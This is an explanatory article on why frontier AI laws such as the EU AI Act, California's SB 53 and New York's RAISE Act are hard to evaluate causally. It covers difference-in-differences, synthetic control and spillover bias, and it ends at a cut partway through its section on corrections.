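# The lack of untreated comparison jurisdictions for evaluating frontier AI regulation

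## What a comparison jurisdiction is supposed to supply

An untreated comparison jurisdiction is a country, bloc or state that a given law does not reach. Researchers use it to estimate what would have happened without the law in a place that adopted it. They have studied minimum wages, tobacco control and public health insurance this way for decades. Researchers studying laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) have few such places to use, because developers sell the same models almost everywhere and often follow one jurisdiction's rules in all their markets, and several jurisdictions now have rules of their own. This makes it hard to tell what a law such as the European Union's AI Act has changed, even when the outcome is easy to count.

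### The counterfactual

The effect of a law is the difference between what happened under it and what would have happened in the same place over the same period without it. Economists call the second of these the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it. The EU of 2026 has an AI Act, for example, and there is no second EU without one. Researchers have to estimate the counterfactual from something else, and the two most obvious substitutes are poor. Comparing the EU with its own past assumes that nothing except the law changed in the meantime, which is implausible in a field where developers release new models every few months. Researchers can instead compare the EU with another country over the same period, but only by assuming that the two places were alike to begin with.

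A natural experiment is a real event that exposes some people or places to a change and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. The textbook case is New Jersey's increase in its hourly minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 on 1 April 1992. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The effect of increasing the minimum wage* (2021) presents restaurants in New Jersey as the treatment group and those in eastern Pennsylvania, just over the state line, as the control group. Card and Krueger's *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1993) found that fast-food restaurants in New Jersey increased employment by 13 percent relative to those in Pennsylvania. Employment at New Jersey restaurants that already paid high wages, and so did not have to raise them, grew at the same rate as in Pennsylvania. This suggests that Pennsylvania was a fair guide to what would have happened in New Jersey without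 the increase.

Other economists disputed the result. *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment* replaced the original telephone surveys with payroll records from 230 restaurants, and found that the standard deviation of employment changes was three times as large in the survey data as in the payroll data. In reply, *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase* (Card and Krueger, 1998) reported no difference between the two states in growth of hours worked in a combined payroll sample, after adjusting for how often each restaurant reported its figures. The later evidence fits "no visible loss of work" better than a 13 percent gain. The two sides disagreed about how to measure employment, but both used Pennsylvania, which had not raised its minimum wage, as the comparison.

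### Difference-in-differences

The calculation behind the New Jersey study has the name difference-in-differences. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace it back to the 1840s and call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. It needs two places and two periods:

Effect = (treated place after − treated place before) − (comparison place after − comparison place before)

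Here, "treatment" means the law, duty or restriction whose effect the researcher wants to know. In a hypothetical case, the EU introduces a safety rule for AI models, while a second country has the same models but no such rule and is unaffected by the EU's. The researcher counts harmful incidents per million users in both places.

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10 | 8 | −2 |
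| Untouched country | 10 | 12 | +2 |

The estimated effect is (8 − 10) − (12 − 10) = −4 incidents per million users. A before-and-after comparison in the EU alone would give −2, which would understate the rule's effect because incidents would have risen without it. The counterfactual for the EU is 12 incidents per million users, which is its starting point of 10 plus the other country's increase of 2. Because this counterfactual was never observed, it has to be inferred from the comparison country, whose increase accounts for half of the estimated effect.

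The two places need not start at the same level. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which some states extended to more adults in 2014 and others did not. Between 2013 and 2014 the average death rate among adults under 65 rose from 419.2 to 428.5 per 100,000 in the counties of the states that expanded, and from 474.0 to 483.1 in the counties of the states that did not. The changes are nearly identical, and the estimated effect is only 0.1 deaths per 100,000. When Baker and colleagues weight each county by its population, however, the estimate becomes −2.6, with a standard error of 1.5. They offer these numbers as a teaching example, not as the best estimate of Medicaid's effect. The unweighted figure describes the average county, and the weighted one describes the average adult. An evaluator of AI rules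 faces the same choice, because a simple average over EU countries gives Malta as much weight as Germany, while an average over users does not.

### What has to be true for the subtraction to work

The formula always returns a number. Whether the number is the effect of the law depends on three assumptions.

Parallel trends is the assumption that both places would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) states it formally. Let Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) be the outcomes before and after, in a world without the rule. The average of Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) must then be the same in the treated place as in the comparison place. Permanent differences between the places cancel out in the subtraction, and so do shocks that hit both equally, such as a new model that causes more trouble everywhere. Anything else that makes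 one place change differently from the other biases the estimate. This is often a problem because legislators do not pass laws at random. Suppose the EU adopted its rule because incidents there were climbing faster than elsewhere, and would have reached 14 without it. The true effect is then −6, and the estimate of −4 understates it by a third.

The estimated effect also depends on whether change is measured in absolute or percentage terms. If the comparison country had gone from 20 incidents to 24, a researcher could apply either an increase of 4 or an increase of 20 percent to the EU. The first puts the EU's counterfactual at 14 incidents and the effect at −6. The second puts them at 12 and −4. When the starting levels differ, the trends can be parallel in both senses only if there is no change in either place.

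Researchers usually check whether outcomes in the two places moved together in the years before the law. Roth and colleagues point out that these tests often lack the statistical power to detect a divergence that matters, and that publishing only the studies that pass them introduces its own distortion. For frontier AI, there are also few earlier years to compare. OpenAI brought these models to a mass public only in November 2022, when it released the chatbot ChatGPT.

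No anticipation is the assumption that the rule changes nothing before it starts. This is doubtful for AI legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 (*What Does AI Success Look Like?*, 2026), and developers had years to prepare before any of its duties applied. Suppose that in the invented case they had begun early, so that the researcher's "before" reading for the EU was 9 incidents instead of the 10 there would have been if nobody had planned a rule. The estimate becomes (8 − 9) − (12 − 10) = −3. The rule still reduced incidents by 4, from 12 to 8, but the estimate misses the part of that reduction that happened before the "before" reading.

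*Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) generalizes the point by separating the decision to adopt a policy from the policy's start. If the trends would have been parallel had the place never decided on the policy, the standard formula gives the effect of the policy minus the effect of anticipating it, which in the example is −4 − (−1) = −3. One remedy is to backdate the law in the data to a time before anyone could have reacted to it, as Abadie (2021) recommends in *Using Synthetic Controls* for a related method. Researchers then have to guess when reactions began. The data do not settle this, because a gap that opens between two places before the start date may come from anticipation, from trends that were never parallel, or from both (*A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, 2026).

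No interference is the assumption that treating one place leaves outcomes in the other unchanged. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) credits the statistician David Cox with first stating it formally, in 1958, and Donald Rubin with making it part of the standard framework for causal inference. In the Medicaid case, it means that an expansion in one state must not alter deaths in another state's counties. In the invented case, it means that the comparison country's 12 would have been 12 whatever the EU did. If developers instead practise global compliance, applying the EU's rule to their product everywhere, incidents abroad fall too, and the estimate shrinks even though the rule has done just as much good in the EU. The same paper cites Michael Sobel's 2006 finding that ignoring spillovers can even make a harmful intervention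 look beneficial.

For AI, these assumptions conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which includes a plan for evaluating India's data protection law, notes that the law takes effect just as generative AI spreads through Indian firms. The plan calls for comparison places that have had the technology without the regulation. The same comparison makes sense for the EU. A country cut off from frontier models would avoid interference, but it would also miss the shocks that new models bring, so its trend would be a poor guide to what Europe's would have been without regulation. A country that uses the models heavily would share those shocks, but it gets the models from the same companies that are adjusting to European law, so the law could affect it too.

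### Synthetic control

Often no single place makes a good comparison. Synthetic control, which Abadie and co-authors developed for laws and events that affect one large unit such as a state or a country, combines several. The researcher assembles a "donor pool" of untreated places, and a computer gives each a weight so that the mixture resembles the treated place as closely as possible before the event. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The gap that opens between the treated place and the mixture after the event is the estimated effect. For example, Abadie describes an estimate of how reunification in 1990 affected West German incomes, in which the synthetic West Germany is 42 percent Austria, 22 percent the United States, 16 percent Japan, 11 percent Switzerland and 9 percent the Netherlands.

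The mixing solves the problem of resemblance but not a shortage of untreated places, since a weighted average of affected countries is itself affected. Abadie insists on keeping places with a similar policy out of the pool. For a study of California's 1988 tobacco control programme, he and his co-authors excluded several states that had started large tobacco programmes or sharply raised their tobacco taxes. Even that may not have been enough. In *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, Cao and Dowd (2019) reanalysed the California case using a method that allows for spillovers, and found evidence of them. Abadie also sees a tension in the choice of donors. Neighbours make good comparisons because they share the treated place's economic shocks, but they are also the most likely to be affected by its policies.

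A small pool also weakens the statistical test. To judge whether an effect could be due to chance, the researcher repeats the analysis as if each donor in turn had adopted the law, then checks how unusual the real result is compared with the others. With four untreated countries, the real result can at best rank first of five, so the p-value, the usual measure of how easily chance could produce such a result, cannot fall below 0.2. Reaching the customary threshold of 0.05 requires at least nineteen untreated countries.

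### One model, many countries, three questions

All of these methods compare places, so their use for frontier models depends on what differs from place to place. A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. The developer sets the weights during training, which is done once at great expense, and then loads copies of the file onto servers. A user in Lyon and a user in Ohio who pick the same model in the same app will normally get answers from identical weights. Differences between countries come from which features the developer turns on, which filters it runs, and whether the service accepts the user at all. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction, treating general-purpose AI models separately from the AI systems built on them.

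The question "What did the regulation do?" can therefore mean at least three things, and a comparison suited to one may be useless for another.

A comparison jurisdiction can help researchers measure how access to a model affects a region. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. To learn what Italians lost or gained, a researcher needs to compare them with similar people elsewhere who kept access during those weeks. Those people can live in countries where OpenAI also faced privacy law.

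It can mean the effect of a regional version, the difference made by giving one region a different version of the same product. The AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* set out the company's plan to comply by using a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the watermark goes on text and code generated in the EU. The right comparison is between people who use the same OpenAI model at the same time with and without the watermark. American users can serve as the untreated group for this comparison even if the AI Act has changed OpenAI's behaviour towards them in many other ways.

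It can also mean the effect on conduct, which is how a rule changes the way developers build, test, secure and document their models. Most people have this effect in mind when they ask whether frontier AI regulation works, but it is where comparing countries helps least. A second country helps only if developers treat its users as though the rule did not exist. Euronews' *EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, answered the EU's marking requirement with a watermark for all users. A researcher who compared Claude's output in Paris and Chicago would find no difference in marking, although the rule had changed the product in both cities. The difficulty is greater for work that a developer does once per model, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release, because there are no separate European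 and American tests to compare. To isolate the effect on conduct, a researcher has to compare the regulated work with that of a developer the duty does not bind, or with similar work the duty does not cover.

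## Why no major market is untouched by frontier AI rules

A country can become unsuitable as an untreated comparison if it has its own frontier AI laws or if companies comply globally with another jurisdiction's laws. Both have been true of the United States, the comparison most people choose, since 2025.

### The European dates

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of it did not apply until later. The duties that matter most to frontier developers, those on providers of general-purpose AI models, began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes two tiers. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some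 exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test the model (including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on numbers.

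The EU AI Act applies regardless of where a company is based. A developer in San Francisco becomes a provider under the Act once it offers its model in the EU, whether through an app, a download or a cloud service. For AI systems built on models, the Act also covers foreign providers if people use the system's output in the EU. *The EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that a single item generated in India and shared on social media in Europe could bring the system's provider within the Act. Commission guidelines say that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough on its own, but the firm finds it unclear how a provider would show that.

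The AI Act's penalties took effect a year after its duties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to request information, ask for access to a model, require measures against risks, fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with developers as the Office's first tool and says the Office expects to use the new powers where talks are not sufficient. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* reported in late August that the Office had not yet pursued any company. A dataset that gives the AI Act a single start date therefore mixes two treatments, a duty without fines from August 2025 and the same duty with fines from August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until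 August 2027 to comply.

An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), then postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use in hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It also gave generative systems already on sale until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as machine-made, but did not change the date for general-purpose models. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July 2026, nine days before the high-risk duties would have begun, so many companies had presumably already prepared for them. A study that used the old dates would attribute those preparations to a law in force, when companies were acting in anticipation of one.

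### The American rules

The United States has no general federal AI law, but three states have approved laws on frontier models, so it is not an untreated comparison for Europe. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, within two months of the start of the European duties. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois had approved SB 315 by June 2026.

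These laws share with the European one the duties that matter most for safety. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and two voluntary frameworks. Four duties appeared in all nine texts: the developer must write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess the model for dangerous capabilities and act to reduce the risks it finds. The EU covers more models and more kinds of harm. Its code extends to large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, while the state laws focus on catastrophes such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, with thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

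An EU–US study of how developers handle catastrophic risk compares two regulated places. At best, it estimates what the European rules add to the American ones, which is much narrower than the overall effect of regulation. For some weeks in 2025, the EU had duties in force and no American state had signed a comparable law, but hardly any outcome could have responded in that time, and developers could already anticipate the state bills.

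States that haven't passed frontier AI laws can't serve as untreated comparisons either, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties on the developer. If a developer tests a model because California requires it, the test also covers the model that people use in Texas.

The federal government has also acted, though without a statute. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before release, and in June settled on a voluntary framework in which companies give the government early access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The AI Act does not require outside testing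 of this kind, so a researcher who coded the United States as the unregulated jurisdiction for pre-release testing could have the treatment and control groups reversed.

Congress may yet replace the state laws. It dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI legislation in 2025. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would suspend state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate draft reported in September would also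 override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block models it considers unsafe (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Both were still drafts at that point, among dozens of AI bills pending in the two chambers (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

Neither draft of federal pre-emption would restore the United States as an untreated comparison, although people sometimes talk about pre-emption as deregulation. Each draft would replace state duties with national ones, which would remove the remaining variation between states. In the Senate version, the national duties could be stricter than anything in force in California.

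### South Korea, Britain and China

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis describes it as much lighter than the EU's law. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with the science ministry, most supervision happens after launch, and the largest fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of turnover, which would be €300 million for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion. A dataset that recorded only whether a jurisdiction has an AI law would give South Korea and the EU the same value.

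Britain has no single AI law and relies on sector-specific guidance. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, much as the American centre does. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023. Slaughter and May also put it among the countries with a lighter touch than the EU, which may be true of the burden on developers. But the Chinese public mostly uses models from Chinese companies, and China differs from Europe in too many ways to show what Europe would have been like without the Act.

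The rules differ most visibly on outside testing, where CSIS's account of the European and American texts and CEPA's of the Korean law give the following picture:

| Place | Main measure | Date | Testing by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Applied August 2025, fines from August 2026 | No general requirement, but the AI Office can ask for access |
| California | SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used any |
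| New York | RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Optional, on the same terms |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Approved by June 2026 | Compulsory |
| US federal government | Access framework | June 2026 | Voluntary, by government |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Passed December 2024 | Optional certification |

The Illinois requirement is the one real outlier, though its audits too cover the model that everyone else uses.

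### When companies carry the rules abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond the EU the "Brussels effect". In its de jure form, foreign legislators copy a European law. In its de facto form, companies follow a European standard globally without any foreign legislation. *EU AI Act*, an article from Privacy Laws & Business, distinguishes both forms from the legal reach of an EU law over foreign companies. This distinction is useful for lawyers, but for someone looking for a comparison country, whether a company changed its American product matters more than why.

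*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) summarizes the conditions that Bradford thinks the Brussels effect depends on. The EU needs a large consumer market, the capacity to regulate and a preference for strict standards. Producers must also find it hard to move their business away from the regulated market, which Bradford calls inelasticity, and difficult or expensive to make a separate version for Europe, which is non-divisibility. Data protection met these conditions well. After the EU passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies such as Apple and Google applied its standards worldwide, and California and Brazil modeled privacy laws on it.

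Frontier AI clearly meets the first three conditions. Inelasticity is less certain, because a developer cannot move its European users but can delay releases to them, and some developers have withheld products from the EU. Non-divisibility matters most because it determines whether American users get the European version. If splitting the product is cheap, a developer can comply in Europe and leave its product unchanged elsewhere, so the United States remains a usable comparison for that rule. If splitting is expensive, the developer has to choose between offering one compliant product everywhere and offering none in Europe.

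Even before the Act was final, researchers disagreed about its likely influence outside Europe. Crum counts Siegmann and Anderljung, writing in 2022, as particularly confident that it would shape AI regulation worldwide, through both companies and legislators. But they expected this only of parts of the Act, and thought large American technology companies were most likely to spread its effects. Alex Engler, also writing in 2022, expected companies to differ considerably in how far they could separate their European operations from the rest. These forecasts are now mostly of historical interest because they concerned a very different version of the law. Legislators added the duties on general-purpose models late, after critics objected that the draft did not deal well with systems like ChatGPT. The high-risk rules, which were central to the 2022 proposal, will not apply until December 2027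 at the earliest.

### What a European version would cost, layer by layer

Whether a developer can divide a frontier model into separate versions for different markets depends on the stage of development, because some stages would cost far more to duplicate than others.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which the model learns from a vast body of text and other data. The AI Act's copyright duty directly affects this stage because developers must identify and respect the wishes of rights holders who have reserved their works under EU law. A developer that wanted to leave those works out for Europeans only would have to pretrain a second model, roughly doubling its largest computing bill. No sensible company would do this just to keep the works in the American version. It will leave them out for everybody, or leave them in for everybody and take the legal risk. Either way,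 European and American users will get models trained on the same works, so comparing the two groups will not show the duty's effect.

In post-training, the developer trains a pretrained model further so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. This takes far less computing than pretraining, so a developer could afford to produce a European variant, but running it is harder. A company with one model can send any request to any free server that holds it, and can use European machines for American customers when it is night in Europe. With two variants, it needs two pools of servers, each with capacity for its own busiest hour. The law firm Slaughter and May writes that serving different models to different regions is often prohibitively compute-intensive. It gives no figures and is reporting what the industry experiences, so the claim is better evidence of how companies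 explain their choices than of the exact cost. A second variant would also need its own safety tests with every release.

Safeguards are filters and monitoring programs that sit outside the model's weights and check requests and answers while people use the model. Developers can generally tell which country a request appears to come from, so they can run a stricter filter for Europe without changing the model. They can also choose where to watermark AI-generated text. Anthropic chose to apply its watermark worldwide, while OpenAI planned one for the EU only. Slaughter and May suggests that Anthropic's choice may partly reflect the cost of separate regional models.

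For serious dangers, though, a regional filter makes little sense even where it is cheap to build. The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks to the EU, including risks from how people use the model. Someone who gets help with a biological weapon from a model hosted in Virginia can endanger people in Lyon. A filter limited to European accounts would leave most of that risk in place, and users could evade it by disguising their location. So whether a safeguard is divisible by region depends on the harm it addresses as well as on the software.

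Security improvements are hard to limit to one country. The upper tier of duties includes protecting the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, from theft. A developer could secure its data centres in Ireland better than those in Ohio, but both hold the same weights, and a thief needs only one copy. If the Act leads a company to guard its weights properly, every country that uses the model benefits.

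The features of the app around the model are at the other extreme. Memory of past conversations, voice, shopping and connections to a user's email are ordinary software, and developers can geofence them, meaning switch them on or off according to the user's location. The companies have experience with this. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article sympathetic to the Act, acknowledges that some American firms redesigned only their European services under earlier EU rules for online platforms. For these features, a country without the rules can still serve as a comparison.

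A company could write a separate European safety framework or training-data summary with almost no effort, but it would gain little, because anyone in the world can read what it publishes on its website. Other documents go only to regulators, and the AI Office can ask for technical documentation that no American authority will see. But the company has to do the underlying work, such as recording how it tested the model, once for the whole world.

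A rule can also fail to produce a regional difference because companies hardly follow it anywhere. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, written before the Commission could impose fines, reports that some developers had published only a paragraph or two about their training data, far less than the law required. Europeans and Americans could read the same thin summaries. A researcher who compared only the two regions would have correctly estimated that the rule had no effect, but would have reached the same estimate if companies had complied fully worldwide.

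### Counting companies that cite the Act

The most widely reported numbers on the Brussels effect in AI come from a Thomson Reuters Foundation project that collects companies' disclosures about their use of AI. The project also produced *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), published with UNESCO. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports the Foundation's analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures, 47 percent are headquartered outside the EU. American companies make up 35 percent of these non-EU companies, the largest share of any country.

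The 47 percent is a share of about 205 companies, because only 13 percent of the sample have a formal framework for governing AI and 53 percent of those refer to the Act. About 96 of the 205 are outside the EU, or some 3 percent of the whole sample, and around 34 are American. The Foundation calls the effect "not yet broad-based", but finds it visible and concentrated where companies have most to gain from the European market.

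The 47 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the sampled companies are outside the EU. If that share were 80 percent, about 4 percent of non-EU companies would cite the Act, compared with about 18 percent of EU companies. That would suggest the Act has most of its influence inside the EU.

A company in Texas that cites the EU AI Act may be legally bound by it rather than adopting it voluntarily. Hajdari's article opens by stating that nearly half of the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later explains that the Act binds any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU. Many of these companies therefore probably cite the Act because it applies to them. Others may follow it for European customers and do something else at home. The data come from company disclosures, so they cannot show whether a company changed its products, or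 whether it would have written the same policy without the Act.

The same data suggest a gap between policy and practice. Companies that cite the Act tend to do well on strategy and board oversight, and the non-EU ones do better than the EU ones. Yet only 12.4 percent of all 2,973 companies have a policy that requires a human to review individual AI decisions. The companies also come from every sector, and most are not frontier developers. An insurer's mention of the Act in its annual report is not evidence of how OpenAI or Google tests a model. The survey is reasonable evidence that compliance departments outside Europe have noticed the law, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the law's effect has reached other countries.

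### The sceptics

Bologa's article for CEPA argues against a legislative Brussels effect, in which other countries copy the EU's AI Act. At the time, Peru had passed laws that resemble the Act and Brazil was debating a bill, but Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Japan and Switzerland had all chosen lighter approaches. Norway, a close partner of the EU, was adopting the Act itself. The article predates the American state laws and the federal testing framework, so its account of a world with few rules is out of date. Its narrower claim that few legislatures have copied the European text has held up better. Slaughter and May, writing after August 2026, call the evidence for a Brussels effect mixed and name South Korea's and Brazil's as the main foreign laws that have something in common with the Act.

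A country with no frontier AI law of its own, such as New Zealand, can still be affected by rules made elsewhere. New Zealanders use models from developers regulated by the EU and California, and those developers have no reason to pretrain or secure a model separately for five million people. A small market is even less likely than a large one to get its own version. A researcher seeking an untreated country would first look for one without a local law, but the lack of a law is good evidence only that local legislators have not treated the country. It does not show what developers have done to comply with rules elsewhere.

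Crum goes further and doubts that the EU is setting a standard at all. He expects what political scientists call experimentalist governance, in which jurisdictions try different rules under great uncertainty, watch each other's results and borrow what seems to work. He thinks AI suits this pattern better than data protection did, because its risks are less well understood and the Act mostly prescribes procedures whose content is still open. This may well describe events since 2025 better than a one-way Brussels effect does. It doesn't help the evaluator, however, because if California and Europe watch each other, each place's rules depend partly on the other's, and there is interference in both directions.

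The most serious doubt is whether the Act caused the practices that developers now share. CSIS notes that the stricter state proposals failed, while the modest ones that became law matched what the industry already did. In May 2024, fifteen months before the EU's duties applied, leading AI companies signed the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include safety frameworks and risk assessments. On this reading, the Act codified existing practice, and developers would behave in much the same way if the EU had done nothing.

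Developers may have adopted safety frameworks because of the EU AI Act and applied them worldwide, an example of the Brussels effect, or they may have adopted them even without the Act. Europe and America would look alike in both cases, so comparing them would put the Act's effect at zero even if it was large.

The order of events somewhat supports the sceptics' view but does not settle the matter. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and by 2023 European legislators were rewriting it to cover generative models, so the companies that signed in Seoul knew that binding rules were likely. CSIS describes governments and companies as having shaped each other's choices, which fits the record better than either simpler account. Without a law, the companies might still have started these practices but then dropped them under competitive pressure. In that case, the Act's effect would appear only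 when a developer wanted to abandon a safeguard but could not.

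## How a partly treated comparison group distorts the estimate

A comparison country that receives part of a rule's benefit makes the rule look weaker than it is. The size of the error depends on the carry-over share, λ (lambda), the fraction of the rule's effect in the regulated jurisdiction that also appears in the comparison country. It ranges from 0, when the rule has no effect in the comparison country, to 1, when the effect there is as large as in the EU.

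### The bias formula

In the invented case of the EU safety rule, incidents would rise by 2 per million users in both places without the rule, and the rule's true effect in the EU, written θ (theta), is −4. The EU's change is therefore 2 + θ. If a share λ of the effect reaches the comparison country, that country's change is 2 + λθ. Difference-in-differences subtracts one from the other:

Estimate = (2 + θ) − (2 + λθ) = (1 − λ)θ

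The common trend drops out, as intended, but so does the part of the effect that carried over to the comparison group. In all six cases below, the EU goes from 10 incidents to 8 and would have had 12 without the rule.

| Carry-over share λ | Comparison country, before and after | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 12 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 10 to 10 | −2 |
| 0.75 | 10 to 9 | −1 |
| 1 | 10 to 8 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 10 to 7 | +1 |
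| −0.25 | 10 to 13 | −5 |

At λ = 0.75, the estimate is a quarter of the true effect. At λ = 1, it is zero however well the rule works. If the share is above 1, the rule appears to cause harm. This is unusual but could happen if, for example, companies abroad have weaker defences, so that the same safeguard prevents more incidents there. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, makes the general point that spillovers shrink the estimate when they are in the same direction as the effect and inflate it when they are in the opposite direction.

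Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, derive the result without assuming anything about how places affect each other. The calculation gives the effect on the treated group minus the spillover on the comparison group. In Donald Rubin's standard framework, each place has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without. If places can affect each other, each has a potential outcome for every combination of treated and untreated places, more than a million for twenty countries. The one that matters here is the outcome with no rule anywhere, which nobody observes in any country once the rule starts. In the example, this outcome is 12, which appears in the comparison country's data only when λ is zero.

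Checking earlier trends does not reveal the problem, because the rule cannot affect the comparison jurisdiction until someone responds to it. The estimate can be wrong even if the two jurisdictions followed exactly parallel trends for years beforehand.

λ is a share of the effect, which is not the same as the share of companies or safeguards that cross the border. Suppose half of the EU's reduction comes from a filter that the developer runs only in Europe, and half from retraining the model for everyone. λ is then 0.5 and the estimate is −2, which is exactly the filter's contribution. The retraining gets no credit. Since the costliest stages of development are also the hardest to divide by region, regional comparisons will tend to make cheap local measures look effective and expensive global ones look useless.

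λ can also change over time. If developers comply in Europe first and everywhere a year later, it rises from 0 to 1 and the estimate shrinks from −4 to zero. On a chart this would look like a rule that was wearing off.

### Interference through the product and through the harm

Global compliance causes interference by changing the product in the comparison jurisdiction too. Researchers can often detect this by testing the product from both jurisdictions. If a feature differs between the two versions, the regulation is not causing interference through that feature.

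Even when a developer changes its product only in the regulated jurisdiction, the change can reduce harm in the comparison country, because an attack prepared in one country can hit another. Suppose a developer runs a stricter filter for EU accounts only. The EU and the comparison country have equal populations and equal numbers of attackers, who choose victims without regard to borders. Without the filter, each place would have 12 incidents per million people, 6 from attackers in the EU and 6 from attackers in the comparison country. The filter stops two thirds of the attacks from the EU, which prevents 4 incidents per million people in each place. Both places end up with 8, so comparing them gives an estimated effect of zero, even though product tests would show a difference between the two places.

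Counting incidents by the attacker's location would help in this example. Attacks from the EU would fall from 10 to 4 per million EU residents, while attacks from the other country would rise from 10 to 12. The estimate would be −8, which correctly adds up the 4 incidents per million prevented in each place. But investigators often don't know where an attacker was. If European attackers routed their requests through Chicago, the records would show a large improvement in Europe even if the number of victims had not fallen.

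For a danger such as an engineered pandemic, λ would be close to 1 whichever country's version contained the safeguard.

Harm can also move abroad, which pushes λ below zero. Suppose European targets become harder to attack, and the attackers turn to a comparison group with four times the EU's population. The 4 incidents per million that the EU avoids become 1 extra incident per million there, so λ is −0.25 and the estimate is −5. This is the most favourable number in the table, but the true effect on the EU is still −4 and the total number of incidents across the two places has not changed.

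The New Jersey minimum wage study shows how much an estimate can depend on the comparison group. Mealli and Viviens return to the original survey figures, which count full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant. Employment rose from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey and fell from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania, which gives an estimate of +2.75. Almost four fifths of that comes from Pennsylvania's decline. If the higher wage drew workers across the state line, and employment would otherwise have stayed flat in both states, then the increase added 0.59 workers per restaurant in New Jersey and reduced employment by 2.16 workers per restaurant in Pennsylvania. To rule this out entirely, one has to believe that Pennsylvania's restaurants would have lost roughly 10 percent of their workers in under a year anyway. Mealli and Viviens claim only that the comparison cannot exclude the possibility that the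 wage increase caused the decline.

### What researchers can recover

A researcher who knew λ could correct the estimate by dividing it by 1 − λ. If λ is 0.75 and the estimate is −1, the true effect is −1 / 0.25 = −4.

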